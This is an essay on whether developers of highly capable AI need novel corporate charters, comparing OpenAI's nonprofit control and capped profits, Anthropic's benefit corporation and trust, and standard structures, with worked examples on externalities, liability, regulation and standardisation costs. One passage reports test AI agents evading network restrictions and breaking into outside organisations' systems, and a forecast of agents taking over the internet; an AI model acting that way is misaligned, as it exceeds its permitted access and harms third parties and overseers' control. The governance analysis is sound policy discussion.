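# Corporate governance for highly capable AI: standard charters or novel structures

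## What a corporate charter decides, and how AI companies came to differ

Corporate governance is the set of rules and habits that determine who runs a company, for whose benefit they run it, and who can remove them. Most companies adopt largely standard rules. Some developers of highly capable AI did not, most notably OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Their founders thought the technology might do great harm or produce enormous wealth, so they set up their companies to give investors less power than usual. Google DeepMind, by contrast, is part of an ordinary listed company, and Meta is one itself.

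### The ordinary Delaware corporation

A corporation is an organisation that the law treats as a separate person. It owns property, signs contracts and owes debts in its own name, and its investors can normally lose only what they put in. To create one, founders file a charter (formally, a certificate of incorporation) with a US state. American startups usually pick Delaware. In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, the legal scholar Gad Weiss attributes this to tax, investors' expectations and cheaper deal-making. The charter sets the company's purpose, the classes of shares it may issue and the votes each share carries.

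Under a standard charter, investors buy shares and elect the directors who form the board. The board appoints the chief executive to run the daily business, approves pay and budgets, and can dismiss the chief executive. Shareholders cannot give the chief executive orders, but if they dislike the company's direction they can elect other directors or sell their shares. They usually vote directly on a few large matters, such as a merger or a change to the charter. Directors owe legal duties of care and loyalty to the corporation and its shareholders. The company can reinvest its profits or distribute them to shareholders, with no upper limit on what a shareholder may earn.

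According to *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025), investors in venture-backed startups usually receive preferred shares, which carry privileges that common shares lack, and insist on board seats because the investment is risky. Control then shifts from founders to investors. In Weiss's account, founders hold the whole board at the start, and each firm that leads a major funding round gains a seat. Founders and investors often come to appoint equal numbers of directors, with a tie-breaking director acceptable to both, and in later years investors may hold a majority. Investors often have vetoes over major decisions well before that. Founders can also end up owning very little of the company. Fan and Nguyen note that at the startup NetScaler, the venture firm Sequoia came to own 60% and the founder 3%.

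Investors want board seats and vetoes because founders know far more than they do about whether the technology works and whether the founders can manage a company. A board seat lets an investor monitor the founders, and a veto guards against both self-dealing and honest mistakes. Whatever the balance between founders and investors, most of the people with power over the board also have money in the company.

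### Other legal forms, and shares with unequal votes

The business corporation is one of several legal forms a company can take. A nonprofit has no shareholders and must devote what it earns to its stated purpose, and a state attorney general can intervene if it doesn't. The owners of a limited liability company (LLC) write most of its rules by private contract, which can reduce or remove the duties that managers would otherwise owe. A public benefit corporation (PBC) has shareholders like any other business corporation, but its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a public benefit named in the charter.

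Multi-class shares are shares in the same company that carry different voting rights. Typically the founders' shares carry ten votes each and the public's carry one. If the founders own a fraction *f* of all the shares, their portion of the votes is 10*f* / (1 + 9*f*). This exceeds one half when *f* exceeds one eleventh, so founders with a little over 9% of the company can outvote everyone else combined. Fortune (2026) described such shares as common among American technology firms, including Meta and Google's parent Alphabet. They are best seen as a variant of the standard charter, since they only change how power is divided among owners. A novel structure instead moves control, returns or duties away from shareholders for the sake of a public mission.

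### How OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI departed from the pattern

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, with donors pledging $1 billion. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, the founders reasoned that a tax-exempt charity could pursue artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people across a wide range of tasks) while "unencumbered by profit incentives". By 2019 OpenAI expected to spend billions of dollars on computing and staff, more than donations would cover, so it created a for-profit arm under the nonprofit's control and opened it to investors on unusual terms.

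Under this "capped profit" rule, investors could earn at most a fixed multiple of their original stake, and anything above that went to the nonprofit. The cap for the first round was 100 times the stake, so $10 million could become at most $1 billion. Most of the nonprofit's directors held no OpenAI equity. By 2024 the for-profit arm was an LLC, and Microsoft had reportedly committed more than $13 billion to it.

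Former OpenAI employees led by Dario Amodei founded Anthropic in 2021. Press reports linked their departure to worries about how OpenAI was balancing safety against profit. Anthropic also needed unusually large sums, and its first large round raised $124 million when the median for that stage was $11 million, according to figures Weiss cites. It incorporated as a PBC, and in 2023 it announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust), whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and would eventually elect a majority of its directors.

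Elon Musk's xAI incorporated in Nevada as a standard company in March 2023, became a benefit corporation (Nevada's counterpart to the PBC) the following month, and gave up that status in May 2024. In October 2025, OpenAI finished turning its for-profit arm into a PBC, OpenAI Group. Investors hold ordinary stock in it, and the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, still controls it.

### Does an unprecedented technology need an unprecedented charter?

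People who answer yes argue that if an AI company cuts corners and causes a catastrophe, most of the victims will not be shareholders, and a board that answers only to shareholders has little reason to consider them. They would therefore give control to disinterested overseers, people with legal rights over the company but no financial stake in it. OpenAI's leaders took this view in 2019, when they presented the capped-profit company as a hybrid of business and charity. So did the lawyers who helped Anthropic design the Trust, including John Morley of Yale Law School and Noah Feldman of Harvard Law School. *Not For Private Gain*, an open letter of April 2025, takes the same view, and its signers included AI researchers, figures from law and finance, and three Nobel laureates. They asked the attorneys general of Delaware and California to stop OpenAI from moving control away from its nonprofit,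 which they believed would remove most or all of the safeguards OpenAI itself had called important.

Weiss is the most thoroughly sceptical of novel structures and sets two tests for them. A structure must change decisions that would otherwise neglect safety, and it must not destroy more value than it protects. Weiss thinks the best-known examples struggle with both. Overseers with every formal right may still give way to whoever supplies the money or computing power, and they often know less about the product than the founders do. A cap on returns does little to restrain an investor who mainly wants early access to the technology. Directors of an ordinary corporation already have wide room to spend on safety. Unfamiliar terms can also put off investors and talented staff, a burden that the median startup can't bear, though a few elite ones can. Some of OpenAI's investors pressed for familiar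 terms too. According to a Reuters report that Weiss cites, the company's $6.6 billion funding round in late 2024 depended on OpenAI changing its structure and lifting the profit cap within two years.

The investors' preference is poor evidence about the public interest, since they stood to gain if the cap was removed, but it is decent evidence that the cap had a financial cost. Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts of their own structures also call for caution, because a company benefits from looking trustworthy. Weiss calls the idea "highly fragile" but does not reject it outright. The remaining dispute is over whether legal control by people without a financial stake still matters when the company badly needs money, and how much that control costs. Fan and Nguyen would avoid this question by having corporate law require a board-level safety committee at AI startups, so that the safeguard would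 not depend on each company's design.

### Who controls the leading developers in late 2026

Stock-market listings have made some of these arrangements easier to inspect, because companies that sell shares to the public must describe who controls them. Musk's rocket company SpaceX acquired xAI and offered its shares to the public in June 2026. SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026) identifies it as a Texas corporation, and its *S-1/A*, a filing with the US securities regulator, sets out its two classes of shares. Anthropic's equivalent filing, its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dates from October. Anthropic (2026) announced that its offering closed on 20 November, with 1.127 billion shares sold at $83 each. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* that OpenAI had filed confidential paperwork in June but had not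 decided when to list.

Much less is public about Safe Superintelligence (SSI), former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever's startup. It had raised $7 billion by August, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reported that the chipmaker took a substantial stake while SSI still had no product. SSI describes its safety work as "insulated from short-term commercial pressures", and Weiss infers from this only that a novel structure is possible.

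| Developer | Legal form | Who chooses the board | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | PBC, privately held | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints all directors | Weiss |
| Anthropic | Delaware PBC, listed | The Trust elects a majority; founders hold 50.1% of the votes for the other seats | Anthropic |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Google, a listed for-profit company | Alphabet's shareholders, through multi-class shares | Future of Life Institute, Fortune |
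| Meta | Listed for-profit company | Shareholders, through multi-class shares | Future of Life Institute, Fortune |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, a Texas corporation | Holders of ten-vote shares elect a majority | SpaceX |
| Safe Superintelligence | Private startup | Unclear from its public statements | Weiss |

Ordinary shareholders of the companies in the conventional rows have less say than the phrase "standard charter" might suggest. Musk holds SpaceX's ten-vote shares (Fortune, 2026) and had 85.1% of the combined votes before the offering (Morningstar, *SpaceX's IPO filing*). Anthropic's filing creates five classes of common stock and offers the public only one of them. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) likens this design to those of Meta's and SpaceX's founders and of the New York Times. Both SpaceX and Anthropic count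 as "controlled companies" under Nasdaq rules, meaning that one holder or group has most of the votes for directors.

Someone who buys a single share in either company therefore gets very little influence. At SpaceX, that influence belongs to a founder with a very large financial stake in the outcome, while at Anthropic founders share it with trustees who have no such stake. This matters to the debate over novel structures because the realistic alternative to disinterested overseers is often a powerful founder, and the complaint that trustees do not answer to shareholders applies almost as strongly to such a founder.

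### Control, money and legal form

Weiss distinguishes three departures from standard practice, which a company can make independently. The first is in who holds control, which startups ordinarily divide between founders and investors. OpenAI gave it to a nonprofit's board, and Anthropic gave most of it to the Trust. The second is in how much investors and employees can earn. Startups ordinarily let them keep whatever their shares are worth, but OpenAI capped the amount. The third is in legal form, where OpenAI used an LLC and Anthropic a PBC instead of the usual Delaware corporation.

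The companies differ more in control, legal form and investor returns than their mission statements suggest. OpenAI once departed from the standard charter in all three. It still has an unusual controller and an unusual form, but its investors now hold ordinary stock. Anthropic changed control and form but did not adopt a profit cap. xAI changed only its form, by holding benefit status for about a year. That status by itself affects neither votes nor returns, and the public did not learn that xAI had dropped it until more than a year later.

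## The case for novelty: harms that shareholders do not bear

The argument for moving control away from shareholders begins with what economists call externalities, which are harms or benefits to people who took no part in a transaction. A factory that dumps waste in a river saves its owners money but harms people downstream. Anthropic built *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, its 2023 explanation of the Trust, around this idea. Customers, workers and suppliers can negotiate terms that account for how a deal affects them, but the general public has no contract with the company and cannot charge it for a risk. Anthropic argued that the larger a company's externalities are, the less likely an ordinary corporation is to serve people outside its contracts. It expected AI's externalities to be unusually large, from threats to national security to great benefits for health. It also thought AI was moving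 too fast for the laws and social norms that restrain other companies, so it turned to its own governance.

Outsiders have already borne small harms of this kind. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) recounts how AI agents being tested at OpenAI got around network restrictions between May and July 2026 and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and found four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the economic damage from the OpenAI incident minimal, but worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The case for a new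 kind of charter depends heavily on forecasts like this one, because a large company could easily pay for the harms seen so far.

### What limited liability leaves out

If courts could make a company pay for all the harm it does, its owners would have good reason to consider that harm before acting. Limited liability weakens this incentive when the harm is very large. Shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares, so once damages exceed what the company is worth, it goes bankrupt and the victims bear the rest.

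The harm from releasing a model can far exceed what shareholders stand to lose. Suppose a firm worth $1 trillion can earn $5 billion by releasing a model, and the release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $50 trillion of harm.

| | The firm's owners | Society as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from the release | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Loss if the harm occurs | $1 trillion | $50 trillion |
| Expected loss (loss × 1/1,000) | $1 billion | $50 billion |
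| Expected result | $4 billion gain | $45 billion loss |

The owners do better by releasing, although society does much worse. In general, let *g* be the gain, *p* the probability of the harm, *H* its size and *W* the worth of the firm. When *H* is larger than *W*, a release benefits the owners if *g* > *pW*, but it benefits society only if *g* > *pH*. With these figures, the owners gain at any risk below 1 in 200, while society gains only below 1 in 10,000. A board that considered only shareholders would approve every release whose risk fell between those two levels.

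A firm worth $1 trillion is realistic. *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Anthropic was valued at $965 billion in its mid-2026 funding round. A smaller developer would have even less reason for caution. If the hypothetical firm were worth $10 billion, its owners' expected loss would be only $10 million.

The example leaves out whatever users gain beyond the price they pay. If that came to more than $45 billion, society would be better off with the release. Such gains could be large (Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in 5 to 10 years), so overseers who refused every risky release would also do harm. No one can measure a probability like 1 in 1,000 for an event without precedent, so directors would have to argue about it, and those with a share in the $4 billion might be quick to accept a low estimate. This is a separate reason to include some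 decision-makers who have no money at stake.

Limited liability also matters only for catastrophes. If the harm were $100 billion, the same owners would bear the whole loss, provided that the victims could prove their case and collect. For harms smaller than the firm's total worth, the externality problem comes mostly from gaps in the law of damages, which better law could close without any change to a charter.

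Compulsory insurance is one way to deal with the larger harms. An insurer that covered the full $50 trillion would have to charge at least $50 billion, and the firm would no longer want to release the model. But Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the capacity of any single insurer and perhaps of the whole industry, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026).

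The same prospectus devotes 69,800 words to risk factors but presents harms as possible costs to Anthropic, according to Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*. A prospectus normally describes risks this way, so this is weak evidence about how the company makes decisions. Chakravorti, a business dean at Tufts University, wants a second document on harms to everyone else. The examples include a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged and a Polish doctor who lost skills by relying on software. These cases come from AI in general rather than from Anthropic's products, and none involves damages larger than a company's worth. They suggest a more ordinary problem, in which people are harmed and nobody makes the responsible company pay.

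A charter can respond by changing who decides and what they must consider. A director with no shares gains nothing from the $4 billion, which removes one motive for taking the risk. The director still needs a motive for preventing the harm, which has to come from a mission or legal duty. Anthropic does both, since the Trust elects most of the board and the directors have a PBC's duty to balance interests.

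### Why the careful company may lose

Competition adds to the pressure, because a company that delays a model for further tests may lose customers, staff and investors to one that doesn't. Amodei describes this as a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that each company controls only the pace of its own work. A company that pauses alone could lose years of work and its place among the leaders without making the world any safer.

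This gives directors at a standard company a reason to hurry, which helps the case for insulating them from shareholders. It also weakens that case, because a company's charter does not bind its rivals. In the invented release, suppose a competitor will offer an equally capable model next month. If the danger comes from criminals having access to that capability at all, waiting costs the firm money and the public faces almost the same risk, so trustees who cared only about the public might well approve the release. If the danger comes from flaws in the firm's own training and testing, waiting removes a real risk, whatever the competitor does. AI developers face both kinds of danger, and much of the disagreement over single-company restraint depends on which matters more.

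Anthropic's conduct in 2026 shows how competition can influence a company that already has disinterested overseers. In February, more than two years after announcing the Trust, it issued version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which links its models' capabilities to safety measures. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay on Substack, recounts that the new version dropped an earlier commitment to pause. Anthropic replaced it with regular risk reports, outside review in certain cases, and goals it called nonbinding. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that it no longer made sense to "make unilateral commitments…if competitors are blazing ahead". The trustees may have agreed, so the episode does not prove that anyone overrode them. It still counts against the idea that overseers without a financial stake will reliably restrain a company when its rivals do not slow down.

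In June, Buntz reported, Anthropic said the world would benefit from being able to slow or briefly halt work on the most advanced models. Amodei went further in a September essay, calling for companies to improve their models more slowly. Anthropic committed on its own only to the first of three steps, giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. The second step requires coordination among companies in democratic countries, and the third requires it among governments. Within days of the essay, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026), Anthropic was considering releasing a new model to counter the momentum of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

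Anthropic took the same position with investors in its October prospectus. Mowshowitz's commentary, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), concludes that Anthropic will bring in the evaluators but will take the other steps to slow down only if the whole industry does. In Mowshowitz's reading, recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, is the core of the business plan, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve it. Anthropic acknowledges in the filing that its success depends on having the best models, and that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" matching safety measures, as Mills reported in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (2026). An investor who read this carefully would not expect the novel structure to produce a unilateral halt.

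Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, answers that a careful company can change what its rivals do, and calls this a "Race to the Top". When Anthropic adopts a safety practice, some recruits choose the company because of it. Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in the practice. Amodei concedes that this works best for the company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the field.

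The recruiting story comes from the person with the most reason to believe it. Better evidence came after the September essay, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, committed OpenAI to the same first step on evaluators. But letting evaluators in costs far less than giving up a $5 billion release, so a rival's willingness to copy the cheap measure is little evidence that it would copy the expensive one. By November Amodei was asking for legislation, including speed limits on self-improvement, and said that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following such rules voluntarily.

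OpenAI's experience is another reason not to assume that a charter will solve the externality problem. A nonprofit has controlled the company throughout. Yet according to a New York Times report described in Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before OpenAI's models started breaking into other organisations' systems. Basu also reported that Altman would delay OpenAI's stock-market listing until the company could "make confident safety decisions". Meanwhile, it was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, who also expect a return.

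### How pollution, drugs and nuclear power compare

Chemical plants, drug makers and nuclear reactors can all harm people who own no shares in them. Society mostly leaves these companies' charters alone and lets ordinary shareholders elect their boards, because courts and regulators limit what those boards may do. Courts award damages to people injured by pollution, and environmental agencies limit what plants may emit. An American drug company must satisfy the Food and Drug Administration that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. Reactor operators need a government licence.

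When companies are racing, outside rules have a large advantage over a charter because they can bind every competitor at once. Requiring prior approval also avoids the problem that owners can lose only a limited amount, since a regulator that refuses the hypothetical release does not need to recover $50 trillion afterwards. Liability works less well for a harm of that size, but it does not require anyone to write detailed technical rules in advance, and it gives a company that knows more about its product than the government does a reason to use that knowledge.

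Nuclear power is the closest precedent for a harm that private insurers cannot cover. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, Congress required reactor operators to carry insurance, and later to contribute to a shared pool after a serious accident, and it limited their liability beyond that. The public therefore bears part of the extreme risk, and keeping that risk small depends heavily on licensing and inspection. If Anthropic is right about insurance, AI would seem to need a similar system, and changing who elects the directors is a poor substitute for inspection.

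Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) makes this point against Amodei's September proposal. Karpf accepts that commercial incentives make the risks worse but asks why the industry should police itself, particularly when the person proposing the slowdown runs the leading company. Regulation changes which uses of a technology make money. The objection applies to a novel charter too, because founders write it, choose its first overseers and decide what counts as the mission.

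### Shareholders who own a piece of everything

Some shareholders would bear more of the harm than the worked example includes. An index fund holds shares in most large companies, so it would lose money if one AI developer wrecked the economy. A fund that owned 5% of every listed company, including the invented firm, would receive $250 million of the $5 billion gain. If the catastrophe wiped $20 trillion off the stock market, the fund would lose $1 trillion, which is an expected loss of $1 billion at a 1 in 1,000 chance. The fund should therefore oppose the release, as it should whenever the catastrophe would wipe more than $5 trillion off the market, one tenth of the total harm in the example.

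On this view, shareholders could use standard voting rights to do some of what novel structures assign to trustees. But share prices do not fully reflect deaths and lost freedoms, and an index fund also profits if faster AI raises the value of its other holdings. The fund may also lack the votes at companies where founders hold special shares, and a founder whose fortune is mostly in one company has a much narrower financial interest than the fund.

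Founders would suffer in a catastrophe along with everyone else, but that has not stopped them from building AI. Nolan notes that Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Someone who holds that view can run an AI company without being indifferent to the danger if they believe that others will build the technology anyway and do it worse. Personal exposure to the harm therefore does little to stop the race to build AI.

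### The reply that law comes too late

Defenders of novel charters can grant most of this and answer that the necessary laws do not exist yet. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, gives reasons to think they will come slowly. Regulators often define the models they cover by a technical threshold, but the most advanced models soon become ordinary, so the rule comes to cover smaller firms that may be unable to comply. Developers also change their methods, and many thresholds written before "reasoning" models would have missed those models, although they were plainly among the most advanced. Ball would regulate the company as a whole instead of each model, and expects a central government regulator to adapt too slowly.

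Ball's remedy, however, is private certification rather than a new charter. Government would license several competing private bodies to certify developers. A developer that joined and met a higher standard of care would gain protection from lawsuits over harm that its customers did with its models. This could move faster than ordinary regulation, and the certifiers would be outside the company. But the scheme is voluntary, and the legal protection removes some of the expected loss that makes owners careful. In the invented example, if the harm came through a customer's misuse, certification could eliminate the firm's $1 billion expected loss from lawsuits. The public would then depend on the quality of the certifier. The slowness of law is therefore a reason to adopt some quicker check, which could be a charter or something else, such as certification.

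A charter can provide legal authority inside the company straight away. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that outside evaluators can examine a model and warn about it, but at most laboratories they cannot stop anything. The directors can, so it matters who elects them until a regulator has that power. Rosenbacke and colleagues also examine fifty older mechanisms of control and find that almost every one began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for others. Banking supervision began as an agreement among the banks, and statute later made it binding. A company's own charter could likewise be a first step towards law.

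The paper also sets a demanding test for any such step. A company should be able to identify the person who can stop a release, the date that power took effect, a measurable record of challenges and decisions, and an occasion when someone used or tested the power. A charter usually provides at most the legal power and its date. Trustees who have never blocked a release might be effective because managers anticipate their objections, or they might be irrelevant, and outsiders cannot tell which from the charter alone.

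### How much American law required by December 2026

The federal government had no general licensing law for AI models, but it could still intervene. A June 2026 executive order proposed a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department nevertheless used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) treats the result as licensing in practice. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026), officials would not disclose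 how the framework works. Officials could therefore act quickly against a particular model, but companies and the public had no published standard for predicting or judging the decision.

Governments do not always use their power to push companies toward reducing harms to outsiders. Nolan reports that in February President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow uses including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon also labelled Anthropic a national security risk. A district court largely sided with the company in August, a divided appeals panel upheld the label in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus warns investors of possible "political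 backlash" over its safety stance. A company that restrains itself can lose a customer as large as the government, and a charter that protects directors from shareholders does not prevent that loss.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compared three major proposals before Congress, none of which had become law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, with evaluations and the power to block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place.

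- The revised FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, contains no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, much as drug law does for medicines.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. It would also allow limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

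The SAFE AI draft comes closest to answering the whole argument for novelty. Liability to third parties addresses the externality, up to what the company can pay, and a common speed limit addresses the race. If Congress passed the draft, much of the public-safety case for unusual charters would weaken, though overseers might still matter during those 18 months and for dangers that the evaluators missed.

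State law requires less. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. Its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, one five-thousandth of the gain from the hypothetical release. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. These laws help outsiders see what a company has promised, but the penalties alone would not change a decision worth billions of dollars.

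The companies' own promises partly fill this gap. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump called "morally binding". The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Basu describes its terms as telling the companies to police themselves, with "four layers of controls and auditing", and Amodei called it only "a start".

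The accord calls for independent board oversight at companies whose directors are chosen in different ways, by a nonprofit, by trustees or by founders. A director can meet the usual stock-exchange standard of independence, with no job at the company and no significant business with it, and still have been chosen by a founder who can remove them.

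## The case for standard terms: certainty, shared experience and cheaper capital

Someone can accept that AI puts outsiders at risk and still want AI companies to keep ordinary charters. Legal terms become more useful as more companies adopt them, and a company that writes its own gives up some of that benefit. Its lawyers have less guidance in a dispute, and investors may pay less for its shares. This argument does not depend on shareholders wanting what is best for the public.

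### How a clause gains value from use

In the 1980s the legal scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel expected charters to vary widely. They reasoned that investors pay more for shares when the rules protect them, so founders who want a high price when they sell shares to the public should write rules that suit their own company. *The Contractarian Theory of Corporate Law* (Klausner, 2006) compared this prediction with more than 600 charters, about half of them from companies selling shares to the public for the first time. The charters hardly differed except in their defences against hostile takeovers, and they left nearly everything else to the default rules of state law. Klausner called them "plain vanilla". The charters of private startups are also much alike. Weiss cites a finding that 85% of the startup charters filed in 2022 followed a single model published by the National Venture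 Capital Association.

Klausner had proposed an explanation in 1995 and developed it with Marcel Kahan of New York University. *Path Dependence in Corporate Contracting* (Kahan and Klausner, 1996) illustrates it with a company that owns parts of several related businesses. If the charter doesn't specify which of them may take a promising deal, state law supplies a general rule, which judges have already applied to many disputes. The company could write a clause that fits its situation better, but its lawyers would have to draft it from scratch and might make a mistake. Nobody would know whether a court would uphold the clause, and investors might misjudge its effect on the value of the shares.

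Some of the benefit of a common term comes from past use, which has produced court rulings and tested wording. The rest depends on other companies continuing to use the term, so that judges apply it to new situations, lawyers stay familiar with it, and analysts can still price shares that depend on it. Kahan and Klausner compare this second benefit to that of owning a video recorder, which was worth more when many people had one because more tapes were available.

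Precedent also makes lawsuits cheaper. Klausner argues that when both sides can predict the result, they settle earlier and speculative claims become less attractive. Managers can then make decisions with less fear of being sued. A judge hearing a dispute over the powers of Anthropic's trustees would have no such precedent and would have to reason from general principles of corporate and trust law.

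The public benefit corporation is a smaller departure from standard terms, since most ordinary Delaware law applies to it. But judges have had few chances to interpret its directors' special duty to balance interests. *Homogeneity Effects in Corporate Law* (2015) accepts that the number of companies using a set of rules matters, but argues that companies also gain when the other users resemble them. A ruling about how a small consumer brand treated its suppliers would give an AI developer's directors only limited help in deciding whether to release a dangerous model.

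Hansmann (2006) finds the usual explanations for uniform charters unconvincing and argues that owners who accept the default rules in effect leave the job of updating them to the state. A listed company may last for many decades, and it has no reliable way to keep amending its charter well as circumstances change. On this view, many of the problems with a novel charter appear years later, when its terms no longer fit and no legislature is updating them.

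OpenAI's terms soon became outdated. OpenAI (2024) said in *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission* that in 2019 it had expected to need about $10 billion to build artificial general intelligence. Five years later it was competing with companies investing hundreds of billions, and it wanted to replace the structure.

Unusual wording can also cause trouble later. *Contractual Landmines* (Scott, Choi and Gulati, 2024) describes one-off additions to standard debt contracts that have no effect for years, until the borrower stops paying and someone uses the odd phrase as leverage. A charter with many special provisions gives similar openings to anyone who later wants to contest control.

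### How poor terms survive

Still, the common term may not be the best one. Kahan and Klausner warn that companies can keep using a term after business conditions have made it obsolete, because each benefits from using the same terms as the others. A term can also spread despite being poor from the start, or suit most companies but not a minority that would do better with a second standard. AI developers could plausibly be such a minority, since the default rules evolved for companies whose mistakes rarely threaten the whole public.

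Kahan and Klausner (1997), in *Standardization and Innovation in Corporate Contracting (or the Economics of Boilerplate)*, looked for these effects in bond clauses that protected lenders against events such as a takeover that loaded the borrower with debt. These clauses became common in the late 1980s. The study found moderate to strong support for the idea that companies gained from using the same terms as others and found it costly to switch. The banks that arranged the bonds also strongly influenced which version companies chose.

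However, *The Strategy of Boilerplate* notes that Kahan and Klausner criticised two features of the standard version: a right to sell the bond back at face value and a trigger that depended on a fall in the borrower's credit rating. If a $100 bond had been trading at $110 before the takeover, a lender who sold it back for $100 would be $10 worse off.

A more expensive case began in 2011, when New York courts interpreted a standard clause in government bonds in a surprising way, putting a market worth trillions of dollars at risk. Choi, Gulati and Scott (2017) found in *The Black Hole Problem in Commercial Boilerplate* that meaningful corrections did not begin to appear until late 2014. In the meantime, borrowers issued trillions of dollars of new bonds with the old wording, even though the parties were sophisticated and had expensive lawyers and an obvious reason to act.

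A client usually judges a contract by how things turn out, and a familiar term produces fewer surprises. Kahan and Klausner therefore suggest that a cautious lawyer may recommend the familiar term even when a custom one would, on average, serve the client better. An AI company whose lawyers advise against a novel structure should ask whether the lawyers are worried about the company or about their own reputations.

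If the trouble with a new term is that nobody else uses it, companies can reduce the problem by adopting the same one. Choi, Scott and Gulati (2019), in *Revising Boilerplate*, found that lawyers changed a standard clause much more readily after an industry-wide event suggested that others would change it too, and that large law firms seemed to speed up the shift. AI companies have done little to standardize their terms on control. OpenAI's nonprofit parent and Anthropic's Trust are different devices, so a ruling about one would only partly settle questions about the other. Both companies do use the PBC form, which Delaware has offered since 2013. Klausner recommended something similar in 2006, a menu of ready-made alternatives in state law so that companies with special needs would not each have to invent their own.

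### What unfamiliar terms cost in money and staff

Weiss explains most fully how a novel structure could make it harder for an AI startup to raise money. Venture investors normally get some say over when the company is sold. If trustees could block a sale to a buyer they considered reckless, investors might be unable to sell their shares, so they would pay less for them at the outset. A cap on returns hurts fundraising more, because most startups fail and venture funds rely on a few enormous successes to make up for the rest.

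Some investors would drop out before negotiating a price. Venture firms meet dozens of companies for each one they back, and Weiss argues that an odd legal form can make them move on before they have studied the business. An LLC is particularly likely to put them off, because it raises tax questions and does not fit the standard documents.

Hiring could suffer too. Startups often pay less than large technology companies and make up the difference with shares that might become very valuable. If the value of those shares were capped, employees might go elsewhere or demand higher salaries, which would leave less money for research. Founders might also put less into a company if overseers could dismiss them on debatable safety grounds.

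Becoming a PBC could, by itself, make hiring easier rather than harder. Weiss reports a suggestion that technology companies become PBCs partly to attract younger employees and customers, and Amodei says some recruits choose Anthropic for its safety practices. Weiss reasons from how startup finance usually works and does not estimate the size of any of these effects.

Suppose a firm needs to raise $10 billion. Investors would value it at $100 billion before the new money if its terms were familiar, but at $90 billion if they were unfamiliar.

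| | Familiar terms | Unfamiliar terms |
|---|---|---|
| Value before the new money | $100 billion | $90 billion |
| Money raised | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Value after the new money | $110 billion | $100 billion |
| Share of the firm sold | 9.1% | 10% |

The share sold is the money raised divided by the firm's value after the new money. If a firm raises $10 billion at a value of $100 billion instead of $110 billion, its existing owners give up an extra 0.9% of the firm. If the lower value reflected only investors' nervousness and the firm was really worth $110 billion, the new investors would receive shares worth $11 billion for their $10 billion. The founders, staff and earlier investors would in effect have paid $1 billion for the novel terms.

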